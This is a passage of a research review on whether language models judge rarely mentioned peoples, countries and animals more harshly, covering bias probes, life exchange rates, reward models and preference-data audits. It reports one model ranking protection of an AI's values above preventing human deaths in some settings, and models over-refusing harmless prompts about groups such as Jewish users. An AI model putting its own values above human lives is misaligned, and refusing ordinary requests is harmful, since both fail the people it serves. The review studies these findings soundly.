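Esiobu and colleagues also tested more directly whether bias is related to how often terms appear, and found no strong relation. For each of four types of identity (gender and sex, race and ethnicity, religion, and age), they compared how unevenly its terms appeared in several corpora with how biased two chatbots were in an earlier study. Terms for age had the most uneven frequencies, but one of the chatbots, BlenderBot 2.0, was least biased about age.

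This is poor evidence that frequency doesn't matter. Four data points can reveal only a very strong relation, and the researchers acknowledge that the corpora were not the ones used to train the chatbots. The test also measured whether uneven frequencies within a type correlate with more bias overall, not whether the rarer groups get worse treatment. Comparing each term's frequency with the negative regard for that term would have been more informative.

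### Does the tone of the training text carry over?

When training text mentions a group often, a model's tone toward that group seems to follow the tone of the text. In *Language-Agnostic Bias Detection in Language Models with Bias Probing*, Köksal, Yalcin and colleagues (2023) compared BERT's tone with that of its training text for 30 nationalities and ethnic groups. They trained a small classifier to detect positive or negative sentiment in BERT's vectors, using example sentences that didn't mention nationality. They then gave BERT sentences such as "This Syrian person is neutral" and measured how the sentiment changed when they replaced "Syrian" with a blank.

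To measure the tone of the training text, the researchers searched English Wikipedia and a collection of books for every sentence that mentioned one of the groups. They hid the group's name so that it couldn't influence the rating, then had another model rate each sentence's tone. The correlation between the tone of these sentences and BERT's bias was 0.59, so tone explained about 35% of the variation in bias.

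The published counts show almost no correlation (about 0.06) between the logarithm of the number of sentences and BERT's bias.

| Group | Sentences | Average tone of sentences (0 to 1) | BERT's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentinian | 5,000 | 0.70 | +0.13 |
| Ethiopian | 17,000 | 0.64 | −0.23 |
| Filipino | 27,000 | 0.72 | +0.22 |
| Syrian | 43,000 | 0.55 | −0.20 |
| German | 593,000 | 0.63 | −0.21 |
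| American | 1,554,000 | 0.72 | +0.08 |

Köksal and colleagues suggest that the low score for Germans comes from texts about the world wars. They also note that texts about nationalities with many English speakers tend to be more positive, perhaps because members of those groups wrote some of them.

One would expect this of learned associations. But even the rarest term here appears in about 5,000 sentences, far more than a small people is likely to have. In the shrinkage formula with k = 50, the category would make up only 1% of the estimate for a group with 5,000 mentions, so this study would not detect a default even if BERT used one for much rarer groups.

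Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Care*, studied whether models reproduce the associations between groups and diseases in their training data. They counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared near words for six racial and ethnic groups in a corpus called The Pile. They then measured the probability that models trained only on that corpus assigned to sentences such as "Asthma patients are usually Hispanic in America". This produced two rankings of the groups for each disease, one from the corpus and one from the model.

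Pacific Islanders came last in both the corpus and the models' rankings, but the rankings often differed for other groups. White people ranked first in the corpus for 87 of the 89 diseases, while the models put either Black or white people first for most of them. Indigenous people ranked second from last in the corpus for 86 diseases, but the models nearly always put Hispanic people there.

Even the agreement about Pacific Islanders may have little to do with disease, because models assign a lower probability to sentences containing a rare name, whatever the topic. The researchers tested Llama 2 in several languages. The 70-billion-parameter model ranked white people first for all 89 diseases in Chinese and Black people first for all 89 in Spanish, so such rankings seem to depend mostly on the words for the groups.

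Chen and colleagues also had official figures on how common 15 of the diseases are in each group. The models' rankings had almost no correlation with these figures, in which Indigenous people often came first. Neither Llama 2 nor any of the four versions with further training ranked Indigenous people or Pacific Islanders first for any disease, in any of four languages. A doctor who relied on such a model could underestimate an Indigenous patient's risk, even if the model always wrote warmly about Indigenous people.

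### An early study of nationality and internet use

The idea that models are harsher toward countries with little presence online goes back at least to *Nationality Bias in Text Generation* (Venkit, Gautam and colleagues, 2023), a study of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The researchers had GPT-2 write 100 stories for each of 193 nationalities from openings such as "The French people are", then scored the stories with VADER, a program that rates text from −1 to +1 by its positive and negative words.

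Sentiment averaged 0.495 in stories about countries with the most internet users and 0.176 in stories about those with the fewest. Averages by income ranged from 0.254 for rich countries to 0.089 for poor ones. The researchers reported correlations of 0.818 between sentiment and internet users and 0.935 between sentiment and economic status.

These correlations look much stronger than they are. Correlating the four or five group averages gives almost the same numbers, so the correlations most likely describe the groups rather than 193 separate countries. The average for countries with the most internet users is also higher than the score for France (0.375), which the paper lists as the most positive country, so the two figures can't be on the same scale.

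South Sudan (−0.728), Tunisia, Sudan, Sierra Leone and Libya had the most negative scores, and GPT-2's stories about them often included words such as "terrorist" and "dead". But San Marino, a rich country with about 34,000 people and therefore very few internet users, was among the five most positive. A low score also doesn't necessarily mean contempt, because VADER measures the sentiment of a story rather than regard for the country.

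Venkit and colleagues also scored 50 news articles from or about each of the countries with extreme scores. The articles about South Sudan averaged +0.169, so GPT-2's stories about the country were far more negative than ordinary journalism. GPT-2 may have exaggerated the negative tone of its training text, or it may have reproduced that tone quite accurately. The text came from pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted, and they probably share more articles about South Sudan's civil war than about its daily life.

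### Separating frequency from wealth and content

South Sudan is poor, English text mentions it much less than France, and much of its coverage concerns war. Any of these facts could explain GPT-2's hostile stories, and the same problem affects most comparisons between countries. Zhou and colleagues' correlation of 0.82 between a country's frequency and its GDP shows how serious this problem is. If wealth affected a model's tone and frequency had no effect of its own, the two would still be correlated:

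r(frequency, tone) = r(frequency, wealth) × r(wealth, tone)

If wealth and tone had a correlation of 0.5, for example, frequency and tone would have a correlation of 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.41. A researcher who looked only at frequency and tone could easily conclude that models describe some countries more negatively because they are rarely mentioned.

A study of all 193 countries could probably separate the effect of how often a country is mentioned from the effect of its wealth. Frequency and wealth have a correlation of 0.82, which would roughly triple the variance of the estimated effect of frequency, so 193 countries would provide about as much information as 63 would if the two were unrelated. Researchers would also have to measure the tone of the training text about each country, as Köksal and colleagues did. Neither Elbouanani and colleagues nor Venkit and colleagues counted mentions of countries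 or measured that tone, so the gaps they found between rich and poor countries aren't evidence about rarity.

Other findings, which don't depend on comparing rich countries with poor ones, show that being rarely mentioned isn't enough to make a model judge a group harshly. Models described nonsense groups about as kindly as they described many real ones, and they described Alaska Natives more kindly than much more familiar groups.

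Wealth also doesn't easily explain the finding that tone carries over, because Köksal and colleagues got different results for the same nationality in different languages. In one example sentence, a Turkish model gave "Greek" a score of −0.17 and a Dutch model gave it +0.40, although Greece's wealth is the same in both cases. Turkish writers probably mention Greeks, their neighbours and historical rivals, more often than Dutch writers do, so in this case more mentions went with a worse score.

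Models may still have harsh defaults for particular kinds of rare groups. A model might judge any small African country harshly because of the texts about larger ones in its training data. The best test would be a poor, peaceful country that gets little coverage, such as Kiribati or São Tomé and Príncipe. If models judge it as harshly as they judge poor countries in general, even though the few texts about it are friendly, they are probably using a default.

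## Do models value the lives of rarely mentioned groups less?

In the best-known test of how models trade off human lives, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued lives in Pakistan above lives in the United States, although its training text almost certainly mentions Americans far more often than Pakistanis. But the test compared only large, well-known countries, and the size of such a preference depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

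### From choices to exchange rates

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two outcomes, such as saving a number of lives in one country or a number in another, by replying "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, and they also swapped the order of the options, because models sometimes choose the same letter when they have no preference. GPT-4o always took $10,000 over a car and the car over $1,000, but when the options were the car and $3,000, it picked "A" in both orders. Averaging the two orders counts this as a 50–50 tie.

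The researchers then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model prefers it. Because answers vary, they treated each utility as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

The function Φ turns 0 into 50% and 1 into 84%. A program finds the means and variances that best match all the model's choices. To compare different numbers of lives, the researchers fitted a curve for each country:

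U(N) = a · ln(N) + b

Here N is the number of lives saved, a measures how strongly the model responds to N, and b is higher for countries the model favours. The exchange rate between two countries is the ratio of lives saved at which their utilities are equal.

Suppose a model prefers saving ten people in country Y to saving ten in country X 84% of the time, and both variances are 0.5. The gap in utility is then 1. If a is 1 for both countries, it takes e¹, or about 2.7, lives in X to match one in Y. If a is 0.4, it takes e^2.5, or about 12. The same preference can therefore produce a much more extreme exchange rate when a model's choices depend little on the number of lives, and such a model will appear to value some lives far less than others.

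### The opposite of what frequency predicts

GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China well above lives in the United States. It would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. If it simply favored the groups mentioned most in its training data, Americans and Christians should have ranked near the top.

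GPT-4o's order also doesn't closely match how favourably models write about each group. In the regard tests by Esiobu and colleagues, "atheist" was among the most negative terms for all five models. Those models were older, so the comparison is loose, but a model might well write unflatteringly about a group and still choose to save its members. The country audit in the previous section found that models favour rich Western countries when they judge qualities such as credibility, roughly the reverse of GPT-4o's order.

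These results can't show whether models use a default category for rare groups. Even Pakistan must appear in a huge number of documents, so by the shrinkage formula its category would hardly affect the estimate. Mazeika and colleagues say their method can compare animal species, but they report no exchange rates for them.

### The same choices in different settings

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether preferences like these stay the same when the task changes. Five models, from a small Llama 3.1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose between pairs of outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task. The 50 outcomes included preventing one death in each of seven world regions, saving 100 elephants or 100 bees, owing money, and nuclear war. Each model compared every pair ten times in each order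 and setting, making 122,500 choices per model, and could reason briefly before each choice.

The overall ranking was very stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings. A high correlation is unsurprising, because a model will rank a cure for Alzheimer's disease above nuclear war whatever it is writing. Rankings within a single category were less stable. The right-hand column below shows the correlation between the two settings that agreed least for each model, averaged over the five models.

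| Category | Average correlation between settings | Least similar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Human life | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Animals | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| The model's own survival and values | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Money | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Power for AI systems | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| World events | 0.96 | 0.92 |

For Qwen3, the lowest correlation for human life was 0.42. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, preventing changes to an AI's values ranked above preventing a death in six of the seven regions when the task was a school essay, in two when it was a video script, and in none in the other settings.

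Trhlik and colleagues also asked the models questions such as which of two countries had better "vibes" or cooler people. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, changing the task produced a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, while rewording the question did so in 10%. When the prompt included no task, all five models leaned further toward the Global North than their average across the settings. Most earlier studies, including the one of GPT-4o, used prompts without a task, so they may have tested models in a slightly unusual setting.

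Exchange rates changed more than rankings. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. Each rate is a ratio of two utilities, not of two numbers of lives, so we can't apply this factor directly to the comparison between ten Americans and one Japanese person. Such ratios also become unstable when one utility is close to zero, which probably explains some of the most extreme changes (a factor of 38 or more for about one pair in twenty).

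Trhlik and colleagues didn't retest GPT-4o or compare lives in individual countries, so GPT-4o might value lives in Pakistan above lives in the United States in every setting. But it would be surprising if the ten-to-one ratios stayed the same across settings. It is better to read an exchange rate as a fact about a model in one setting than as a stable value.

A model's preferences in forced choices may also have little influence on what it does elsewhere. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026), seven newer models consistently ranked countries, religions, animal species and policies. The researchers then told each model that if its essay, translation or other work won a competition, the sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Judges preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is close to chance.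 Simply urging the models to do well produced the better piece 76.8% of the time.

### Why might a model favour poorer countries?

A model may have learned that people in some countries need more help. Pakistan is poorer than China, and China is poorer than the United States, so GPT-4o's order for these three countries fits this explanation.

*Need or Reputation?* (AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan, 2026) tested this more directly. The researchers had models play a professor who could share a paper, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people, one from the Global North and one from the Global South. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the person from the South, while two small open models favoured the one from the North. The researchers used a classification that puts rich countries such as Qatar and Singapore in the South, so they could separate the effect of the regional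 label from that of income. The three large models strongly favoured people from low-income countries but had little or no preference for the South when the two countries were equally rich. The small models favoured the North regardless of income, which could reflect a preference for familiar countries or for prestigious ones.

This is fairly good evidence that need affects the large models' choices. It doesn't show whether they learned to favour the needy from pretraining text or from post-training because, as AlDahoul and colleagues point out, the large models differ from the small ones in size, training data and post-training. Giving one model the same choices before and after post-training would help, but Mazeika and colleagues mostly tested finished chat models.

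Need also can't explain everything GPT-4o did. Japan is a rich country, and atheists are not obviously needier than Christians. Post-training might have taught the model to avoid favouring the groups that dominate English text, which would fit both cases. More specific associations, such as Japan having a good reputation, would also fit.

If post-training did teach models a rule about favouring disadvantaged people, they don't apply it to every question. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked five models how much compensation a user should get for a 60-minute delay to an appointment, varying only the user's country. Across 193 countries, the models recommended the most for users in Europe and mostly the least for users in Africa. Models probably use information about wages to answer a question about compensation, and information about need to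 answer one about saving lives. The format also differed, since these models named an amount instead of choosing between two people.

Forcing models to choose may cause part of the effect. In a pilot study by AlDahoul and colleagues, the models considered one request at a time and approved all of them, wherever the person came from. Forced choice can therefore make a very slight preference visible. It shouldn't create a consistent preference for one country where none existed, because a model with no preference would choose each country half the time once researchers averaged the results across both orders of the options.

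The wording of the prompt might, however, make a model appear to value some lives more than others. In the prompt that Mazeika and colleagues used, the two options are "observations about the state of the world", so a model could treat them as two pieces of news. Surviving a serious illness is more surprising in a country with few hospitals than in the United States, and arguably better news. A model could prefer to hear that news without valuing the person's life more. Researchers can rule out this reading by stating in each option who dies as well as who is saved.

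The evidence so far counts against a simple preference for frequently mentioned groups, at least in large models, and suggests that need explains part of the inversion. But it can't rule out a preference for rarely mentioned countries, because poor countries also tend to be rare in training text. Comparing India with San Marino would help separate the two explanations, since India is much poorer but has far more text about it. A model should favour India if it responds to need, and San Marino if it prefers rarely mentioned countries.

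### Do familiar animals fare better?

Studies of how models treat animals mostly compare familiar species with one another, and they don't show that models treat more familiar animals better. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models 1,003 statements that treat animals as things to use, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. The models recognised 86% of the statements as speciesist (discriminating by species) but judged only 34% morally wrong.

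Among the six species with the most statements, the models judged the largest share wrong for rabbits (69%) and the smallest for sheep (27%). The other four were fish, pigs, chickens and horses, so none of the six is obscure. The gap may not be due to species alone, because the models also judged fur wrong (49%) much more often than meat (28%), and the statements about rabbits may have involved fur more often.

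The researchers also had four models continue openings about killing, processing or eating an animal. When the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, the models went along with it 59% of the time on average. When it was a cat, dog or dolphin, they objected 95% of the time. Chickens almost certainly appear in more text than dolphins do, but much of that text is recipes. As with people, the way an animal is described probably matters more than how often it is mentioned.

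Even this preference depended on the question. Seven models showed almost no preference when asked whether to save a dog or a pig from a sinking boat, while people tend to choose the dog. The models also nearly always chose to save one human over 100 dogs or 100 pigs.

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested actions by having nine models control tractors in a simulated harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or steer around it, which usually used a little fuel. Every model drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points. This looks like the reverse of the result for written continuations, but the wild animals here, such as boars and opossums, are not much like the pet cats and dolphins in that comparison.

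Every model also drove over boars more often than pigs. Domestic pigs descend from wild boars, so a difference in their capacity to suffer is unlikely to be the reason. "Boar" is probably the rarer word, which would fit a preference for familiar animals, but Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the models spare farm animals partly because those animals are worth money. The wild animals also included mice, squirrels and rabbits, which are familiar animals.

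The instructions mattered far more than the species. GPT-5.6 Terra drove over only 0.4% of the animals when its instructions said the crew would be scored on morality, among other things, and drove over every animal when they didn't.

None of these studies compared how models treat a species with how often it appears in training text. Researchers could add word counts to the rankings that Zhou and Ackerman collected, but they would also need to include obscure species and measure the tone of the text about each one. Lampreys would be a good choice because much of the English text about them probably describes them as pests in the Great Lakes of North America. A model should value lampreys about as much as other fish if it treats them as typical fish, but less if it has learned from the text about lampreys in particular.

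## What happens to groups that preference data leaves out?

A group can be better off missing from preference data if most of the prompts that mention it are hostile. In the most direct experiment so far, researchers took a widely used dataset and deleted every prompt that contained any of 50 identity terms. Models trained on the remaining data refused fewer harmless questions about nearly all the groups. They also refused fewer harmful requests overall, so the groups may have lost some protection.

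### How preference training treats an unnamed group

If no annotator has compared answers about Mandaeans, the reward model scores them anyway, and the effect depends on how training uses the scores. In the standard theory, which Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, set out, training changes the relative probability of two answers, A and B, as follows:

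P_new(A) / P_new(B) = [P_old(A) / P_old(B)] · e^(β(r_A − r_B))

P_old and P_new are an answer's probabilities before and after training, r is the reward model's score for that answer, and β sets how closely training follows the scores. Suppose a model is three times as likely to describe a Mandaean grandmother as a refugee than as a teacher. If the reward model scores both answers equally, the ratio stays at three to one, so training preserves the imbalance from pretraining. But the reward model may have learned from comparisons about other minorities to prefer the less stereotyped answer. If it scores "teacher" two points higher and β is 1, "teacher" becomes about 2.5 times as likely as "refugee".

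Many developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes each preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. If none of the answer pairs concerns Mandaeans, DPO doesn't directly adjust the model's answers about them. But it still changes parameters that the model uses when it writes about them, so its tone may shift.

In both methods, the model extrapolates its treatment of an unnamed group, partly from pretraining. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. Christian and colleagues describe two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. For one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to forms of "Love" and the Llama-based model to forms of "Freedom".

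Ten leading reward models showed a similar split. Those built on Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, and those built on Llama favoured words about achievement. The pretrained versions of Gemma and Llama differed in the same way. The difference persisted when Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical data.

The experiments did not test groups, but the results suggest that pretraining can affect a group missing from the preference data in two ways, through the language model's starting probabilities and through the reward model's scores. If a reward model picked up a hostile association with Mandaeans in pretraining, it might reward hostile answers that annotators would have rejected.

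### An audit of the Helpful and Harmless data

Anthropic released its Helpful and Harmless dataset in 2022, and developers have used it to train more than 200 models. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) examines the dataset's contents.

The dataset has two parts. For the helpful part, about 73% of the total, crowdworkers asked a model for advice or assistance and chose the more helpful of two answers. For the harmless part, they tried to provoke the model into harmful answers and marked the more harmful of the two, and the other was treated as the preferred answer. Anthropic deliberately left "harmful" undefined, and the crowdworkers' questions ranged from violent crimes to what the model would write in alphabet soup.

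Chehbouni and colleagues searched the prompts for 50 identity terms. "American", "old" and "young" were more common in the helpful part, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmless part. In the surrounding text, words such as "oregano" and "squash" were typical of the helpful part, and slurs and words about crime were typical of the harmless part. One crowdworker asked why all Black people are drug dealers.

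Only 6,724 of the 160,800 training examples (4.2%) had a prompt with any of the 50 group terms, or about 130 per term if spread evenly. The terms are fairly common, so a people as obscure as the Mandaeans probably appears in very few prompts or none.

The preferred answers in the harmless part were often bad. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of these conversations and judged 11.8% acceptable, meaning that the model refused or explained why the request was harmful. In another 44.5%, the model was harmless only because it failed, for example by misunderstanding the question or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and annotators had preferred them only because the alternative was worse. These percentages are approximate, since two readers of the same conversations agreed only moderately (0.50 on Cohen's kappa).

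A model trained on these comparisons could learn that a good response to a prompt about Muslims is to say that it doesn't understand. It could also learn to imitate the milder of two insults.

### Taking the groups out

To find out what models learn from this data, Chehbouni and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B on three versions of it: the full dataset, the helpful part alone, and the dataset without any example whose prompt contained one of the 50 terms. They chose old, small models because newer ones have already had safety training, which would have made it hard to tell what came from this dataset.

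They then tested the models on 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest, a set of questions designed to reveal excessive caution. The table shows how often each model refused.

| Model | Safe prompts, helpful part only | Safe, full data | Safe, terms removed | Unsafe prompts, helpful part only | Unsafe, full data | Unsafe, terms removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 23.2% | 0.1% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
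| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 17.2% | 1.4% | 44.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% | 1.0% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

To compare groups, the researchers inserted each of the 50 terms into 25 safe questions about absurd forms of discrimination. GPT-2 trained on the full data refused 92% of these questions when they were about African Americans and 88% when they were about Hispanic people, but only 30% when the term was "young" and 20% when it was "older". When the terms were removed from the training data, refusals fell for almost every group.

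Models trained only on the helpful part of the preference data almost never refused, so they could hardly have refused questions about some groups much more often than others. Even if all their refusals of safe XSTest prompts had been on the 25 questions about real groups, they would have refused only about 1% of those questions.

The differences between groups fit the idea that a model learns to associate a name with danger when the name appears mostly in attacks. Removing the prompts weakened that association, but it also removed some of the safety training, which could have reduced refusals whatever the prompts were about. A version with the same number of randomly chosen harmless examples removed would have separated the two effects.

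Many of the "refusals" were probably signs of confusion. The researchers counted any answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of answers from GPT-2 trained on the full data, compared with 0.1% after training on the helpful part. When asked how to terminate a contract, Pythia trained on the full data apologised and said it didn't understand, while the version trained without the identity terms gave an ordinary answer about notice periods. That question has nothing to do with groups, so the models had evidently learned to fail more generally.

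The experiment also removed all 50 terms at once, so it can't show what happens when the data leaves out one group but still covers similar ones, which is the usual situation for a rarely mentioned group.

### Absent or mentioned mostly in attacks

If the preference data never mentioned Mandaeans, a model asked about Mandaean weddings will probably try to answer, perhaps badly. If the data mentioned them mainly in insults, the model may refuse, and a Mandaean user would then get worse service than a Methodist asking about Methodist weddings.

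The risks are different if the user asks for a cruel joke about Mandaeans. A model can learn to refuse from seeing many such requests about them, but if it has seen none, it must apply what it learned about other groups. Removing the identity terms raised the toxicity of GPT-2's continuations of toxic openings from 0.19 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, which may reflect this kind of lost protection. Pythia and OPT showed no significant change.

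In preference data, a hundred attacks on a group and a hundred ordinary questions about its food could have opposite effects on whether a model will talk about the group. As with pretraining text, a count of mentions would not show this difference.

Reward models also show traces of the hostile contexts in which some groups are mentioned. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. In one model built on Gemma, "blacks" was among the lowest-scoring answers, near "killers" and "rapist". They also found low scores for "Jews" and "homosexuals", and suggest that harmlessness training may be the cause. The word "blacks" is often derogatory, so its low score is weaker evidence of bias against Black people than it first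 appears.

The reward models also gave frequent tokens higher scores than people's preferences would justify, which could disadvantage groups with rare names. The effect is limited because, in the formula above, training depends only on the difference between two answers' scores. If a user asks about Mandaeans and both answers name them, a fixed penalty for the name cancels out. The penalty would matter if the user asked for an example of a religion, because the model would then be less likely to choose Mandaeism.

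### Transgender and nonbinary people across the stages of training

Transgender and nonbinary people appear rarely in preference data, and often in heated discussions. In *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) searched three public preference datasets for five terms such as "transgender" and "non binary". They found 1,043 examples in a dataset drawn from Reddit, 250 in the Helpful and Harmless data and 12 in the third. The Reddit examples included arguments about transgender athletes, and some of the Helpful and Harmless examples contained insults or sexual material.

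The researchers compared 16 models, made up of two Pythia and two Llama models of different sizes, each in four versions. One version was only pretrained. Another was also trained to imitate sample answers, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning. A third went straight from pretraining to DPO, and the last had both supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

Each model continued 90,000 openings that state a person's gender identity, such as "Alex is genderfluid and". A classifier then rated the regard each continuation showed for that person. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often regard was negative for transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse identities than for binary ones.

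| Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | DPO only | Fine-tuned, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

DPO alone clearly narrowed the gap in both Pythia models. Ovalle and colleagues also count Llama 7B as an improvement, but its change of 0.2 points is well within the margin of error. In Llama 13B, DPO more than doubled the gap.

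In every model, the gap was largest, or tied for largest, after both stages. Most of the increase in Llama 13B came from fine-tuning, while in Llama 7B the two stages contributed about equally. So preference training can reduce a bias or make it worse, depending partly on the model it starts from.

Ovalle and colleagues offer a possible reason why fine-tuning does harm. When developers fine-tune a model on preference data, it learns to imitate the preferred answers but isn't trained on the rejected ones, which would show what the annotators were trying to avoid. This explanation fits the audit by Chehbouni and colleagues, who judged 43.7% of the preferred answers in the harmless part to be harmful. But Ovalle and colleagues didn't test the explanation by changing the data.

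In one example, the pretrained Llama 13B continued an opening about an "out and proud bigender person" with a supportive account of a slow transition. After DPO, the model wrote that the person was living a lie and feared being fired. The researchers read a sample of continuations that had changed from neutral to strongly negative and found that the most common themes were rejection, hardship and sex. Some of these stories may be sympathetic, so a larger gap in regard doesn't always mean greater contempt.

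A further test looked at what DPO itself had rewarded. Although DPO has no separate reward model, its effect on an answer works as a kind of score:

implicit reward = log(P_new / P_old)

An answer's implicit reward is positive if DPO made the answer more likely. The researchers compared the implicit rewards within 15,600 pairs of stigmatising sentences that differed only in the group they named, for example sentences saying that a group is unfit for professional work. With no bias, each version would have the higher reward half the time. In seven of the eight models with DPO, the version about transgender or nonbinary people had the higher reward significantly more often, and in Llama 13B with both stages it did 91.5% of the time.

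Because all the sentences were stigmatising, the test can't rule out that DPO made any sentence about transgender people more likely, including praise. Swapping the groups in complimentary sentences would show whether it did.

The starting model's biases explained little of the result. The correlation between the starting model's preference for a stigmatising sentence and the final model's choice was at most 0.21 in the Llama models and negative or near zero in the Pythia models. This makes it unlikely that preference training merely left an old bias in place, at least for this group. More of the original bias might survive for a group with no examples in the data.

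### Refusals in newer models

Refusal rates as high as 92% no longer seem to occur, but differences between groups remain. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, from Llama 2 to models of about early 2025, and measured how often each model refused harmless prompts and how often it produced harmful content when a prompt invited it to.

Llama-2-7B refused 8.9% of harmless openings taken from Wikipedia, Llama-3-8B refused 2.8% and Llama-3.1-8B refused 0.5%. On harmless statements about minority groups, the same three models refused 6.6%, 17.1% and 8.6%. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of the harmless statements about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos. When somebody wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish, Llama-3-8B declined to respond because the answer might seem discriminatory.

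One would expect such refusals if "Jewish" appeared in the safety data mainly in attacks, as it did in the Helpful and Harmless dataset. Al Hasan and Biswas couldn't check this because they didn't have the training data for these models.

They also conclude that models protect prominent racial and religious groups well but disabled people less well, perhaps because safety data contains few attacks on disabled people. Their figures for each group give little support for this. Airavata, an Indian model, produced harmful content for 9.0% of the hostile prompts about mental disability, far more than for any other group. But in DeepSeek-R1-7B, the two disability categories had the lowest rates of all 13 groups, at 0.05% and 0.08%, compared with 0.59% for Jewish people. Most of the other models had tiny rates for every group.

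Native Americans are probably the least mentioned group in this test, but the models didn't consistently treat them worse than other groups. Llama-3.1-8B produced harmful content about them at its average rate, DeepSeek-R1-7B at slightly below its average, and Airavata at somewhat above its average. However, Native Americans are better known than most of the world's peoples.

The results on harmful content are also less reliable than those on refusals. Al Hasan and Biswas used two other language models to judge the answers. Their ratings matched almost perfectly on which models refused too much (a correlation of 0.99), but much less on which produced harmful content (0.36). For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate of harmful content was ten times as high under one judge as under the other.

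How often a model refused harmless prompts was almost unrelated to how often it produced harmful content (a correlation of −0.03). In one test, Airavata refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts and complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both measures. So a developer doesn't have to make a model refuse harmless questions about a group to protect that group from abuse.

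In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) gave seven reward models questions in which one answer relies on a stereotype. All seven did worse on questions about disabled people than on questions about some other groups, such as women and Hispanic people. However, the questions differ from group to group, and those about disability may be harder. Adding a description of a group to the prompt didn't reliably reduce stereotyped choices, and it made two of the five models tested more likely to choose them.

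### Which stereotypes do reward models avoid?

A reward model may have learned to avoid stereotypes about some kinds of groups but not others. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested 27 models, including 16 dedicated reward models, on StereoSet, a collection of short contexts that each have a stereotyped continuation and one that goes against the stereotype. For example, a sentence about an Arab man has one continuation in which he is probably a terrorist and another in which he is a pacifist.

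The leading model, Skywork-8B, chose the continuation that went against the stereotype in 60% of the pairs about religion and 57% of those about race, compared with 42% for occupations and 36% for gender. These differences nearly cancelled out, so the model looked almost perfectly balanced overall, at 49%. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly preferred gender stereotypes and none preferred the opposite. On race, seven preferred the stereotype and seven the alternative.

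Ghazaryan and Dönmez infer that current preference data reduces racial and religious stereotypes but not those about gender and work. The Helpful and Harmless data would fit this inference, because when Chehbouni and colleagues sorted its attack prompts into ten topics, one was racist language and none was sexism. But many of the reward models Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied were trained on other data, and annotators might also find gender stereotypes more acceptable than racial ones.

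A reward model's measured bias also depends on the test. On another test, which changed only the pronoun in a sentence about somebody's job, six of the 16 reward models leaned male, four leaned female and six showed no clear preference. ArmoRM-8B showed almost no bias on that test, but it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet among the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely.

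Some reward models seem to avoid stereotypes by favoring text that is off topic. InternLM2-7B scored an unrelated sentence higher than a stereotyped one that followed from the context 56% of the time, and more often when the context concerned race or religion. Training with such a reward model could produce evasive answers about the groups that safety data covers most. The preference for unrelated sentences disappeared when the researchers added an explicit instruction to continue the text, so it may not carry over to ordinary use.

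Reward models that scored higher on a standard test also tended to avoid racial and religious stereotypes more. The link disappeared when Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared only reward models built on the same family of language models, so much of the difference may come from the underlying language model, as it did for "Love" and "Freedom". Preference data could easily have covered the groups in the stereotype test. The choice of language model would presumably matter even more for a people that no annotator has ever compared answers about.

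## Does fairness learned for one kind of group carry over to another?

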